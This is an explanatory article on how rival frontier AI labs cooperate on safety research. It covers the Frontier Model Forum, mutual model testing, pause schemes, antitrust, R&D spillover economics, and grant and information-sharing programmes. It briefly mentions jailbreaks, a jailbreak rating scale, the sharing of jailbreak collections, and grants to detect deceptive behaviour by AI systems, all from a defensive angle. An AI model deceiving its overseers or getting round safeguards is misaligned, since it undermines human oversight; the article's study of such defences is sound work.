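# Joint AI safety research among rival frontier labs

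## What can rival AI labs pool without ceasing to compete?

In joint AI safety research, competing developers carry out, pay for or publish work together on the dangers of advanced AI. The developers are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and a few other frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. In 2023 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit, to work on safety and security. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models.

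The Frontier Model Forum, in *Our mission*, counts a model as frontier if it outperforms every other model that has been widely deployed for at least twelve months, on either ordinary benchmarks or tests of dangerous capability. The threshold rises as models improve, but the twelve-month condition means a lab can trail the leader by some months and still qualify. The Forum deliberately chose a loose definition to admit more of the firms that could contribute.

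### Safety work and the capability race

Safety research includes several kinds of work. Alignment research tries to make an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. Security work protects a model from theft, attack and misuse. Both depend on evaluations, the tests of a model's abilities and behavior that labs use to judge risk. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), by Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, adds the study of harms that no single accident or misuse explains, such as job losses or military conflict. It also counts a willingness to delay a release, or to drop a project that does not meet a high safety standard, as part of responsible development.

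Delay hurts a lab because the labs are in a capability race, a competition to build more powerful models first. The first company to field a new kind of system can lock in customers and secure chips, data and researchers before they run short. Askell and colleagues conceded that latecomers sometimes do better, since they can draw on the leader's research and know more about the market. They also doubted that the race has an end point. A lab may have to keep ahead indefinitely, and the closer its rivals are, the more tempting it is to save time on testing. If one lab does so and gets ahead, the labs it has passed have a reason to do the same. All of them may end up in roughly the same positions as before, with riskier products.

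The labs' leaders now describe the problem in similar terms. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned of a commercial race to the bottom and called for slower gains in capability. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI also said that development needs to slow. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) attributes the continued pace to competition at home and abroad, the White House's desire to keep its edge over China, and the prospect of record share offerings, although OpenAI has said it will not go public this year.

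Rival firms in other industries have long worked together on pre-competitive research, whose results help all of them and do not decide who wins customers. Some do this through a consortium, an organisation that competing firms fund and govern together. SEMATECH, which American chipmakers set up in the 1980s, is the best-known case. Askell and colleagues saw no contradiction in applying the idea to AI, since labs that all keep investing in safety can still compete in research and products. Business scholars call this mix of cooperation and competition "coopetition".

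Some safety work is clearly pre-competitive, such as a warning about a group of hackers, but it is less clear how much of the rest is. Amodei describes Anthropic's aim as a "race to the top", in which AI companies compete on safety. If a safer model wins customers, the techniques behind it are a commercial asset, and a lab that shares them gives up some of its advantage. For example, a training method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably is both a safety result and a selling point.

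### Four kinds of cooperation

*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025), a paper on American antitrust policy, lists seven ways labs could work together directly, which fall into four kinds.

| Kind of cooperation | Forms on Felstead's list | What Felstead expects from them |
|---|---|---|
| Joint research | Testing each other's models; pooling computing power; building models together for use in evaluations | Labs catch dangerous behaviour that one of them would miss, and smaller labs can afford heavy testing |
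| Information sharing | Reporting incidents and near-misses; exchanging alignment methods and evaluation metrics | Labs avoid repeating a rival's mistakes or duplicating its work |
| Common standards | Open technical standards for evaluations and for the governance of models | Outsiders can compare and audit results |
| Agreed limits on development | A pause when a model crosses a set safety threshold | Developers gain time to investigate and repair |

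In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic conducted joint research by running their own internal evaluations on each other's models, so each model went through tests its developer had not designed. Felstead saw a possible weakness in the choice of models. All of them were already public, and tests at that stage come too late to delay a launch.

The clearest example of information sharing is an agreement that the Frontier Model Forum's member firms signed in March 2025. According to the Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing*, it covers three categories: flaws in models, including jailbreaks (techniques for getting round a model's safeguards); threats, such as the people and methods behind attempts to break into or manipulate a model; and "capabilities of concern", such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. Felstead found very few public details of how the exchange works.

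The labs are also working on a common standard for rating jailbreaks. Without one, two companies may rate the same jailbreak differently, and a security team may work on a trivial flaw before a serious one. In the Frontier Model Forum's *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats*, assessors score a jailbreak on how much capability it unlocks, how broad that capability is, how easily an attacker could use the technique and how easily someone could discover it. The Forum has opened version 1.0 to public comment until 21 December 2026. It has yet to establish whether different assessors reach similar ratings, and the scale would be of little use if they did not.

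Agreed limits are harder to illustrate because the best examples are promises and designs. OpenAI's charter commits the company to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI does. The charter defines artificial general intelligence as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Felstead pointed out that the charter doesn't make clear which projects would qualify. The promise would presumably become an agreement only if the rival accepted the help.

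Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett worked out a fuller scheme in 2023. Under it, when a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer stops work on it and on similar models. The other developers learn of the failure and stop comparable work too. During the pause, researchers analyse the capability and put precautions in place, and work resumes only when the models meet certain safety thresholds. According to Felstead's summary, such a scheme could rest on public pressure, a contract between the labs, a shared auditor, or law.

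A lab that shares test results or adopts a common rating scale can still build what it likes. A joint pause, however, restricts what the labs compete to produce, so it attracts most of the legal trouble. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that four consumers have already gone to court, alleging that Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google agreed to slow AI down.

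### From trade association to merged project

Labs can organize this cooperation through institutions that range from loosely to tightly integrated. The more integrated the institution, the more secrecy, money and control over its own decisions each member gives up.

A trade association such as the Frontier Model Forum requires the least of rival labs. The Forum has the tax status of an American business league. Its members fund it through fees, and their representatives make up its board. The Forum's *Membership* requires a firm to publish its guidelines for evaluating and reducing risk, show that its safety reviews may delay or suspend a release, and commit to at least three years of financial support. A member thus loses some privacy about its procedures, but it still decides alone whether to release a model and whether to exchange information with other members.

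Rival labs can pool money for research grants without opening their models or files to one another. The Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* describes a pool of more than $10 million for independent research, with contributions from the Forum's founders and from philanthropists such as Schmidt Sciences and Jaan Tallinn. Contributors give up sole control over which questions their money funds, and a grantee may publish unwelcome findings. The Meridian Institute, an outside organisation, ran the fund until it announced its own closure in June 2025. The Forum has managed the fund since, which brings the choice of grants closer to the companies that pay for them. The fund is small by the industry's standards. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, expected that a single frontier training run would soon cost billions of dollars if trends held.

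Money matters less in mutual testing, since the main expense is staff and computing time. Each lab exposes its weaknesses, because a competitor's researchers learn where its model fails and may publish what they find. If the model is already on sale, the loss is bearable, since any determined customer could have found many of the same faults. Testing before release would catch problems earlier, but it would also show a rival what is about to reach the market. In both cases, the model's owner still decides whether to release it.

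In a staffed joint laboratory, members would lend researchers and pay for common premises and equipment. The pooled computing power and jointly built test models on Felstead's list would fit this arrangement. Members would decide the research programme together, so that no company could steer it alone or easily keep a finding to itself. Secrecy is the hardest part. Researchers on loan bring their employer's knowledge with them and return with knowledge from the other companies. A laboratory that studies the alignment of the most advanced models also needs access to such models. Either the members share their own, revealing whatever that access exposes, or the laboratory trains one and becomes another frontier developer.

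A merged project ends separate development. Belfield outlined a partnership between the United States, its allies and private companies that would carry out frontier training runs at facilities with extensive security controls. It would eventually absorb the remaining projects, with access to scarce advanced chips as the incentive to join. Member companies would share their methods, pool their capital and no longer decide independently what to train or when. Belfield argued that such a project could be safer, more secure and more legitimate than giant projects run by technology companies or single states.

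A consortium lies between that arrangement and open competition, in which every lab does its own safety work and keeps the results. It centralises part of the safety work, while each member still trains, releases and sells its own models. All the members can draw on better safety knowledge, but they still have reasons to release models early. A lab could run a test the consortium had developed, see a poor result and release the model anyway, unless the members had agreed on limits or a government had imposed them.

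### Two meanings of legitimacy

Supporters of pooling believe it lowers the risk from advanced AI. Felstead argued that coordinated safety work can achieve more than piecemeal improvements at separate labs, and that it gives each lab a stake in the others' commitment to safety. Sceptics believe pooling mainly makes the companies look responsible while they keep racing. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) dismissed the labs' call for an antitrust exemption as "a ruse".

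Both camps care about legitimacy, which can mean either that people think well of a body or that it answers to the public, so that outsiders can inspect its work, overrule it and penalise those who break its rules. A body can have one kind without the other. A panel of eminent scientists may be widely trusted despite having no power over its funders, while a government inspectorate with full legal powers may be thoroughly disliked. The sceptics suspect legitimacy cover, meaning public trust or political room that a safety body gains for its members without lowering risk to match. To prove this, they have to show that the trust is real and that risk has not fallen with it.

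Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei about the race to the bottom but asked whether the industry should police itself, noting that Anthropic was winning the race at the time. A companion newsletter, Karpf's *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), challenged Amodei's comparison of METR's monitoring of Anthropic to bank supervision. METR is a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and it can report what it sees but cannot fine anyone. Karpf argued that bank supervisors have an effect only because serious government penalties stand behind them.

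Amodei has since moved some way towards this view. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he proposed principles for legislation alongside Anthropic's voluntary steps, and wrote that keeping control of a model depends partly on whether its developers are "willing (or required)" to hold it back. The requirement matters because a willing developer can change its mind when a rival pulls ahead.

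Because its members fund it and fill its board, the Forum is better placed to earn a reputation than to provide accountability. It is also unclear whether the standards body that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are now planning could provide accountability. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that its model is the American regulator that oversees brokers and investment firms. But the three companies intend to launch it without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

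## When do rivals gain from joint research?

A joint body's need for outside oversight depends partly on what its members would do without it. Economists have studied this question since the 1980s, mostly with manufacturers in mind. Their models suggest that rivals often profit from planning research together, but don't always do more research as a result. The outcome depends on how much of the benefit of one firm's research reaches other firms without payment (the spillover), and on whether members bind themselves to contribute.

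### Five conditions for cooperation

Askell and colleagues described AI safety as a potential collective action problem, in which every company would be better off if all of them were careful but each expects to do better by cutting corners. Like pollution, a race to the bottom on safety harms the public, and it also leaves the companies worse off. A price war is a collective action problem too, but customers gain from it while the companies lose.

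Askell and colleagues set out a lab's choice as a table of payoffs. The numbers here are illustrative, and each is the payoff to the lab in the left-hand column.

| | Rival is careful | Rival cuts corners |
|---|---|---|
| Lab is careful | 10 | 2 |
| Lab cuts corners | 12 | 4 |

Whatever the rival does, the lab gets 2 more by cutting corners. If both labs reason this way, each gets 4, when each would have had 10 if both had been careful. Suppose a new liability law lowers the payoff for cutting corners against a careful rival from 12 to 8. The lab then does better by being careful if it thinks the chance that its rival will be careful is above one half. If the payoff for being careful alone also rises from 2 to 3, that threshold falls to one third.

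The five conditions for cooperation in Askell and colleagues' paper each change one part of this sum. Trust is the probability a lab assigns to its rival being careful. Shared upside is the value of both labs being careful, and shared downside is the damage if neither is. Exposure is what a lab could lose by being careful alone. Advantage is what it could gain by cutting corners when its rival is careful. Cooperation is more likely when trust, shared upside and shared downside are high and exposure and advantage are low.

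Exposure currently looks like the hardest of these to fix. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus Anthropic filed for a sale of shares as showing that the company will accept embedded evaluators on its own but will slow down only if the whole industry does. On this reading, Anthropic also expects to lose to its rivals unless it can use AI to speed up its own AI research, so it would have a great deal to lose by being careful alone.

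Trust can grow or collapse quickly, since each lab's confidence in the other depends on how much confidence the other shows. Repeated dealings help, because a lab that breaks its word today can expect retaliation later. But Askell and colleagues warned that very rapid progress would make the situation more like a single round, with little time for retaliation to matter. They also admitted that real labs don't simply choose between two options. A lab can spend a bit less on testing than it promised, or neglect a risk without meaning to, and its rivals may be unable to tell.

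Joint research can improve several of these conditions. A shared solution to a safety problem makes it easier to be careful, which lowers both exposure and advantage. Researchers who work together also learn what the other labs are doing, which can build trust. Askell and colleagues did not work out how much research the labs would choose to do, but economists have a standard model for that.

### Two firms and a spillover

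The model comes from d'Aspremont and Jacquemin (1988), in *Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers*. Two firms first choose how much research to do and then compete by choosing how much to produce. The market price is P = a − bQ, where Q is their total output, so the price falls as they produce more. Firm i has a unit cost of

c − x_i − βx_j

where x_i is its own research, x_j is its rival's and β is the spillover. At β = 0 a firm gets nothing from its rival's research, and at β = 1 it benefits as much as the rival does. Research costs γx_i²/2, which means that each extra unit costs more than the last.

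Once both firms have done their research, firm i's output is

q_i = [(a − c) + (2 − β)x_i + (2β − 1)x_j] / 3b

The term in x_j is the effect of the rival's research on firm i. That research lowers the rival's costs, which reduces firm i's sales, but through the spillover it lowers firm i's costs too. A firm's sales depend twice as much on its own costs as on its rival's, so the two effects cancel out when β is one half. Each firm's research hurts the other when β is below one half and helps it when β is above.

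Firms that choose their research separately ignore this effect on the rival. Each firm then does

x = (a − c)(2 − β) / [4.5bγ − (2 − β)(1 + β)]

If they choose research jointly to maximise their combined profit, while still competing on output, each does

x = (a − c)(1 + β) / [4.5bγ − (1 + β)²]

Choosing research levels jointly therefore raises research only if β exceeds one half. The following figures use a = 130, c = 30, b = 1 and γ = 4.

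| Spillover β | Research per firm, chosen separately | Research per firm, chosen jointly | Price if chosen separately | Price if chosen jointly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 11.4 | 7.2 | 54.2 | 57.5 |
| 0.5 | 9.5 | 9.5 | 53.8 | 53.8 |
| 0.8 | 7.6 | 12.2 | 54.2 | 48.7 |

The firms earn more when they plan research together, whether spillover is low or high. At β = 0.2, profit per firm rises from about 1,177 to 1,208, partly because the firms no longer spend money to take sales from each other. At β = 0.8, it rises from about 1,320 to 1,355. Customers benefit only when spillover is high. Rivals' eagerness to plan research together is therefore poor evidence that they will do more research.

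Some firms may also join research ventures to collude over products. *Do Research Joint Ventures Serve a Collusive Function?* examines a policy change that affected how useful these ventures were for collusion but not for research. After the change, the probability that a firm would join one fell by 30% on average. This is consistent with some firms joining in order to collude, but it doesn't establish that AI labs would do the same.

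The conflict between research and price becomes sharper when firms also cooperate on output. At β = 0.8, two firms that set both research and output together would each do 14.1 units of research, more than in any row of the table, but they would charge 67.3. For high spillovers, d'Aspremont and Jacquemin found that full cooperation comes closest to the socially best amount of research, while cooperation on research alone comes closest to the best amount of output. They originally reached the same conclusion about research for low spillovers. In a correction, d'Aspremont and Jacquemin (1990) found instead that when spillovers are low, firms come closest to the best amount of research if they compete on both research and output.

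According to the correction, spillovers (β) also tend to be larger for general, pre-competitive research than for work on a specific product, because it is harder for one firm to keep the benefits to itself. They are also larger inside a research agreement than outside it, and an integrated laboratory with perfect communication would bring β to 1. Katz (1986), in *An Analysis of Cooperative Research and Development*, reached similar conclusions with a different model. Industry-wide agreements tended to benefit society when they concerned basic research, when spillovers already existed and when firms could share a lot of what they learned. They also did better when competition in the product market was weak, but competition in frontier AI is strong.

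### Free-riding inside a joint venture

Two firms can agree on how much each will spend on research without sharing their results. A joint venture can do both by carrying out the research once and giving all the results to both firms. *SEMATECH Revisited* (Flamm and Wang, 2003) summarises what Kamien, Muller and Zang (1992) and later economists found about such ventures. The comparison is of "effective" research, meaning a firm's own research plus whatever reaches it from others. Joint ventures produce the most effective research when their members commit to a level of funding together, and the least when each member decides separately what to put in.

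The cause is free-riding, or benefiting from shared work while contributing little to it. When a member pays for extra research, its competitor receives the same results, so the member gains no cost advantage. If it pays nothing, it still receives whatever the others have paid for, so each member limits its spending. A binding commitment prevents this because the members set the budget based on what the results are worth to all of them, and none can cut its share after the others have paid.

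Under the 1988 formulas, with β at 1 and the other numbers as before, each firm does 6.25 units of research if the firms decide separately and 14.3 if they decide together. Each firm's unit cost falls by 12.5 in the first case and by 28.6 in the second.

Committed funding ranks first in both models, but the arrangement that ranks last differs between them. In the 1988 model, when β is 0.2, a venture with uncoordinated funding still beats two closed laboratories that have agreed on their budgets, because that agreement lowers unit costs by only 8.7. The models also differ in what leaks between firms. In the version that Flamm and Wang described, a rival's research spending adds to a firm's own, whereas in the 1988 model the rival's results do.

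Sharing results freely without agreeing on funding can also do harm. Katz found that innovation falls when firms license their results to one another without royalties. This matters for the labs because promising access to existing work is easier than paying for new work. Members of the Frontier Model Forum are committed to paying their fees but not to sharing what they know. These models suggest that members are more likely to free-ride on the exchange of knowledge than on the fees.

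Most of the models also assume that every firm in the industry joins. A lab that stays out of a safety consortium can still read its publications, and it gains if members have fewer accidents that would damage the whole industry. Members also don't pool all their research. SEMATECH's members funded common projects while competing on others, and economists have disagreed about how this affected the chipmakers' own research spending. *The Allocation of Resources to Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D* models two firms that do joint and separate research at the same time, and finds that the joint share is between 20% and 80% of the total and rises with spillovers. In that model the two kinds of research reinforce each other, so a consortium need not replace the labs' own safety teams.

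One remedy for free-riding is to make contributions compulsory. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, suggested that governments require frontier labs to insure against catastrophe. If the labs had to buy this cover from a mutual insurer, which its policyholders own, their premiums could pay for safety research that benefits them all. Trout acknowledged that an insurer would have little reason to fund speculative new ways of building AI that have no bearing on the products it covers.

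### When one lab's accident hurts them all

The spillover is probably large for at least some safety research. Trout pointed out that its results consist mainly of ideas and algorithms, which are harder to keep from competitors than physical equipment. Researchers can also take what they know to a new employer, since non-compete clauses are void in California, where many of them work. The problem should be worst for exploratory work, which costs a lot at the start and may produce a general insight that anyone can use. Small improvements to an established training method are easier for one company to exploit.

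Accidents add another kind of spillover. After a major accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979, the public and regulators turned against the entire American nuclear industry. Trout argued that a disaster at one AI lab could likewise damage the reputation of all the others. In that case, research that prevents the disaster benefits rivals even if they never see the results. The model's β would then be higher than the flow of knowledge alone would suggest, which favours joint choice.

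Whether rivals gain from joint safety research depends on the kind of accident it would prevent. If one company's chatbot gives customers bad advice, they may switch to a rival's, and the rival gains. Labs all have the same interest in preventing an accident only if it is serious enough to discredit the technology or bring new restrictions on everyone. Trout had no AI accident on that scale to study and relied on the comparison with nuclear power. That comparison seems reasonable if the public blames a disaster on AI in general, but less so if it blames a single reckless firm.

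A shared reputation also encourages free-riding. A lab that cuts corners keeps all the time and money it saves, while much of the damage from an accident falls on its competitors. Good intentions do not fully solve this. Trout cited the "unilateralist's curse," in which several well-meaning developers judge separately whether a system is safe to release, and one mistaken optimist is enough to release a dangerous one. The chance of such a mistake rises with the number of developers. Rivals can therefore gain from sharing test results even if none wants to take advantage of the others.

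### Harm to people outside the labs

When labs decide jointly, they consider what an accident would cost them, but most of the victims may be other people. Askell and colleagues expected companies to spend too little on preventing such harm because they would not bear its full cost to society. They gave the example of a faulty AI system in critical infrastructure, where a failure could affect a large part of society that had never bought the product.

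Suppose an accident would cost $300 billion in total, of which three labs would bear $10 billion each. A research project that cuts the chance of the accident by one percentage point is worth $100 million to one lab, $300 million to the three together and $3 billion to everyone. If the project costs $200 million, no lab will pay for it alone, but a consortium will. If it costs $1 billion, even a perfectly run consortium will turn it down, although its total value is three times its cost.

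The same gap appears in formal models of AI development. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) distinguished the choice best for the labs together from the choice best for society, because the labs' joint choice leaves out losses beyond their own stakes. The d'Aspremont and Jacquemin model, which doesn't include accidents, has a milder version of the problem. Even at high spillovers, jointly chosen research falls short of the social optimum because the firms don't count the part of the benefit that goes to customers.

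The law can make a company pay for harm to outsiders, but a company cannot pay more than it has. Trout estimated that commercial insurers could cover at most about $20 billion for one company, and thought a sudden liability of that size could bankrupt several of the smaller developers, though perhaps not Anthropic, which might raise more money. Anthropic is now much richer, with $131 billion on hand, as Mowshowitz reported from its prospectus. It could survive a $20 billion claim, but not one for the kind of catastrophe it describes in the filing. Anthropic warns investors there that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

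Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, complained that the document contains little about the risks to everyone else. This is a little unfair as a judgement of Anthropic's priorities, since a prospectus exists to inform investors. But it illustrates the economic problem that a listed company has to account to its shareholders for their losses and has no comparable duty to count everyone else's.

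These companies have motives besides profit. Askell and colleagues assumed they were purely profit-driven to examine a bad case, but said they found this implausible because founders and employees also care about how their products affect people. A consortium of such companies might well fund the $1 billion project. But it would depend on that concern for the part of the funding that its members' joint interest does not justify, and competition puts the most pressure on that part.

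### When safety sells

The argument for joint choice weakens when safety helps a lab win customers. Trout gave the example of hallucinations, false statements that language models present as fact. They make businesses reluctant to use AI for important work, so a lab that eliminated them would gain a large advantage. Each lab has a strong reason to work on the problem alone, and its success would hurt the others. This is the low-spillover case in the model, in which firms that choose research together do less of it.

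Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, found a similar effect among businesses that use AI. In Tsoy's model, one provider sells access to a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it in a customer service chatbot. Both the provider and the agencies can pay for extra safety training. An agency whose chatbot makes fewer costly mistakes has lower costs and can take business from the others. Business that moves from one agency to another doesn't raise the industry's total profit, so the agencies spend more on safety than is best for them as a group. The provider may spend too little, because its training benefits every agency and it recovers only part of that benefit in fees.

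Tsoy's model covers ordinary errors and leaves out catastrophic risk. Its main version also has a single provider, so it applies to competition between labs only by analogy. Still, it gives a reason to be wary of any agreement among labs about how much to spend on everyday reliability, because they might agree to spend less.

Competition does much less to prevent rare disasters. Trout argued that customers can't easily see whether a lab has reduced a small chance of catastrophe, and that the benefit may come too late for a company that needs to grow quickly. As evidence of neglect, Trout cited reports of labs rushing tests for dangerous capabilities, OpenAI's disbanding of its team working on controlling future superhuman systems, and a survey in which 70% of machine learning experts said that safety research should have a higher priority. The survey is the weakest evidence because it records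 experts' opinions of the field as a whole and doesn't measure what the labs spend.

Trade secrets complicate the choice of what to pool. Askell and colleagues noted that research ideas, data and code can be hard to separate from a company's product plans. If a lab can keep a safety method secret, the spillover is low, and an agreement to coordinate only budgets would reduce research below what the labs would do separately. Sharing all results and committing funding would still raise research above that level. With the numbers used earlier, each firm does 11.4 units when it works alone at β = 0.2, and 14.3 in a committed venture that shares everything.

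The lab with the best alignment methods would be the hardest to persuade to share fully, because it would give away more than it got back. This imbalance does not arise in the model, where the two firms are identical and each receives as much as it gives. The other labs could compensate the leading lab, for instance by paying a larger share of the costs. Askell and colleagues noted that such redistribution makes cooperation more likely when the total gain is positive but one party would otherwise lose.

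## What has the Frontier Model Forum done?

Since 2023, the Frontier Model Forum has produced guidance documents, overseen research grants and set up a private channel through which members warn each other about threats. It does not run a laboratory. It lets each member decide what to share, which has avoided the problem of a leading lab being reluctant to cooperate.

### Four founders, six members

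Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023. Its plans, described in *Our purpose*, included a charter, an executive board and an advisory board with members from a range of backgrounds. Chris Meserole became executive director that October, and the first employee under Meserole started in March 2024. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. Both had to show the Forum that they were building or deploying frontier models and had a record of including safety measures in development.

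The Frontier Model Forum's entry criteria mostly concern procedures, and a firm can qualify without ever having delayed a launch. A firm must publish guidelines, review safety, pay fees and publicly acknowledge that frontier models pose risks to public safety and society. The Forum also wants evidence that the firm supports outside evaluations and independent research.

Amazon and Meta still appear to be members. Chris Meserole told a US House subcommittee in June 2026 that the Forum had six member firms (*Testimony of Chris Meserole*, 2026). The Forum's home page names only the four founders, but it also features a report from April 2025, when all six belonged, so the page may be out of date. SpaceXAI and the Chinese labs are on neither list.

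Each voting member of the Frontier Model Forum appoints one director, according to Siviq's data from the Forum's first tax filing. The Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* lists six directors, four of whom work in policy or external affairs, including OpenAI's head of national security policy. The other two are Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer and a director of AI and machine learning at Amazon Web Services. People in such posts are well placed to agree on wording and procedures, but less so to run a research programme. The Forum also brings in specialists for particular topics. Its biology working group, for example, met every two months with experts from inside and outside the companies.

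There is less evidence that the advisory board exists. The Frontier Model Forum's description of its governance refers to the board as a future body, and the annual report names only the six company directors.

When the Forum launched, its aims included educating the public and using AI against climate change, according to ITPro's *Big Tech AI alliance has ‘almost zero’ chance of achieving goals*. Its agenda has since narrowed to three mandates: to identify best practices and support standards, to advance the science of AI safety and security, and to help companies, governments, academics and civil society share information. Its four workstreams cover biology, cyberattacks, the security of AI systems, and "frontier AI frameworks", which are companies' written policies for managing the most severe risks.

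Alignment gets much less attention. The Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* lists 18 issue briefs up to July 2026. Judging by their titles, five deal mainly with biology, and only one, on monitoring a model's written reasoning, bears directly on whether a model pursues its developers' aims. This makes commercial sense because a lab gives away little by helping to define a dangerous level of skill in virology, whereas a good alignment method may also be a selling point.

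### A small secretariat

In the year to June 2024, the Forum took in $2 million, almost all of it from membership dues, and spent about $1.03 million. Revenue rose to $3 million the following year. Both revenue figures would fit a flat fee of $500,000 per firm, paid by the four founders in the first year and by all six members in the second.

The Forum was still setting itself up in its first year, when it spent $202,278 on legal fees and $165,105 on advertising. Wages for staff other than the director were only $80,833, since hiring had barely begun. The Forum paid no research grants from this budget. Over the two years, it spent between 55% and 61% of its money on programmes and most of the rest on administration.

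The members also contribute their employees' time, which doesn't appear in these figures and may well be worth more than the dues. Even so, $3 million a year is enough to pay for meetings, lawyers and reports, but not for a serious programme of experiments on frontier models.

### What the AI Safety Fund paid for

The AI Safety Fund has separate funding of $12 million, according to the annual report. Part of it came from philanthropists, but the Forum does not say in the report how much. The fund is therefore weaker evidence of the companies' own commitment than its total suggests.

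The first round of grants gave $4 million to 12 recipients for work on biosafety evaluations, methods for dealing with dangerous capabilities and ways to identify deceptive behaviour by AI systems. The second round, in November 2025, gave more than $5.2 million to 11 recipients for work on biosecurity, cybersecurity, AI agents and synthetic content. The average grant rose from about $333,000 to $473,000. The Forum plans to spend the remaining money on narrow projects that address urgent obstacles to safety research.

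The best-known result is the Virology Capabilities Test, which the non-profit SecureBio developed. It has 322 expert-checked questions about practical problems in virus research, with original photographs and microscope images. The questions cover methods that could serve either medicine or a weapons programme. They focus on troubleshooting because published protocols don't cover every reason an experiment might fail. A model that can explain from an image what went wrong could help a scientist develop a vaccine, or help an attacker past a step that would otherwise have stopped them.

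SecureBio's test is close to an ideal case of pre-competitive research. SecureBio had to build it only once, and safety teams at every lab, regulators and academics can all use it. A lab doesn't lose customers when a rival has access to the same questions. A common test also makes models easier to compare than if each company wrote its own.

The test measures the quality of a model's advice, not whether a novice could follow it in a laboratory. It also reduces risk only if someone acts on the result, and each lab still decides for itself whether to do so. The labs may not have needed to pool money to build the test, since a foundation could have paid for it alone. Their involvement may have mattered more for getting the test used.

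Another grantee, Nemesys Insights, wrote roughly 1,000 prompts to test whether models would help with bacterial weapons. It is withholding the dataset pending a review of whether publishing it would be dangerous. Much of the research that labs most need to share may also be dangerous to publish, which is one reason to share it through a private channel.

### How the information-sharing agreement works

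Before the labs had a formal agreement, the Forum passed on warnings about work its members were publishing anyway. When Anthropic published several jailbreaks and OpenAI published reports on hostile users, the Forum arranged for researchers at the other companies to be notified. Meanwhile, the members' experts and lawyers spent about a year deciding what else the firms could exchange and what legal protection they needed. All the members signed the resulting agreement in March 2025, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*.

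A member starts an exchange when it decides it has something worth sharing. The agreement is voluntary, so a firm can keep a discovery to itself. The information must also fall into one of the three categories described earlier: flaws in models, threats to them, or capabilities of concern. Capabilities of concern also include a model's ability to act autonomously.

At first, only member firms could receive the information. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine purposes for which they may use it, including detecting threats, evaluating models, strengthening safeguards, preparing for incidents and doing safety research. Developers may also use it to train a model, but only to fix known gaps in its safety.

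If one lab finds a prompt that gets its model to explain how to make a pathogen more dangerous, it can share the technique with the other members, who try it on their own models. If it works, they can generate similar prompts and train their models to refuse them. They are not allowed to use the material for unrelated product improvements. Outsiders would have difficulty checking whether members follow that rule, because companies keep their training data and methods secret, and because a model that resists manipulation is also easier to sell to businesses.

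The details of each exchange are confidential. The Forum says its legal and technical arrangements keep the firms within antitrust law and protect their intellectual property. The public is told what categories of information are shared, how the information may be used, and, in general terms, that members have benefited.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026 reports that members have shared security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. It also reports that the Forum has used this exchange to produce guidance and test data for "dual-use" prompts, which are requests that could have a legitimate or a harmful purpose. In May, the Forum added that the first year had led to concrete improvements at member firms.

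These claims are plausible, since a jailbreak that works on one model often works on others. But the Forum did not say how many warnings members had shared or whether all six firms contributed, and it gave no example of a flaw that a member had fixed because of a warning. The Forum could publish yearly totals without revealing any jailbreaks, and the totals would at least show whether members use the channel regularly.

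The Forum has a reasonable argument for keeping the information firms share secret. Firms will share less if they fear that disclosure will lead to a penalty or lawsuit, or help a competitor. The Forum therefore distinguishes information sharing from incident reporting, in which a company formally notifies an authority after a defined event. It wants firms to share near-misses and early warnings voluntarily, and it opposes rules under which taking part in this sharing would trigger a duty to report.

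This probably encourages candour, but it also means six companies could all know about a serious weakness before any government does. Whether a government finds out depends on the reporting laws that apply to the companies and on their own contacts with officials. The Forum's founding mandate included sharing information with governments, but in May 2026 the Forum was still exploring how to do so. It also planned a trial with non-member frontier labs.

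### Protection against copying

Some members have used the Forum to protect their models from imitation through distillation, in which a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". Distillation has many legitimate uses, but the labs call it adversarial when another company sends huge numbers of queries to their models, in breach of the terms of service, and trains its own model on the answers.

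In April 2026, Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the three companies were sharing information through the Forum to detect attempts by Chinese competitors to copy their models through distillation. The companies had begun raising the issue publicly two months earlier. On 12 February, Google reported on distillation and OpenAI wrote to a congressional committee on competition with China. On 23 February, Anthropic published an account of the attacks and the Forum issued a brief on the subject.

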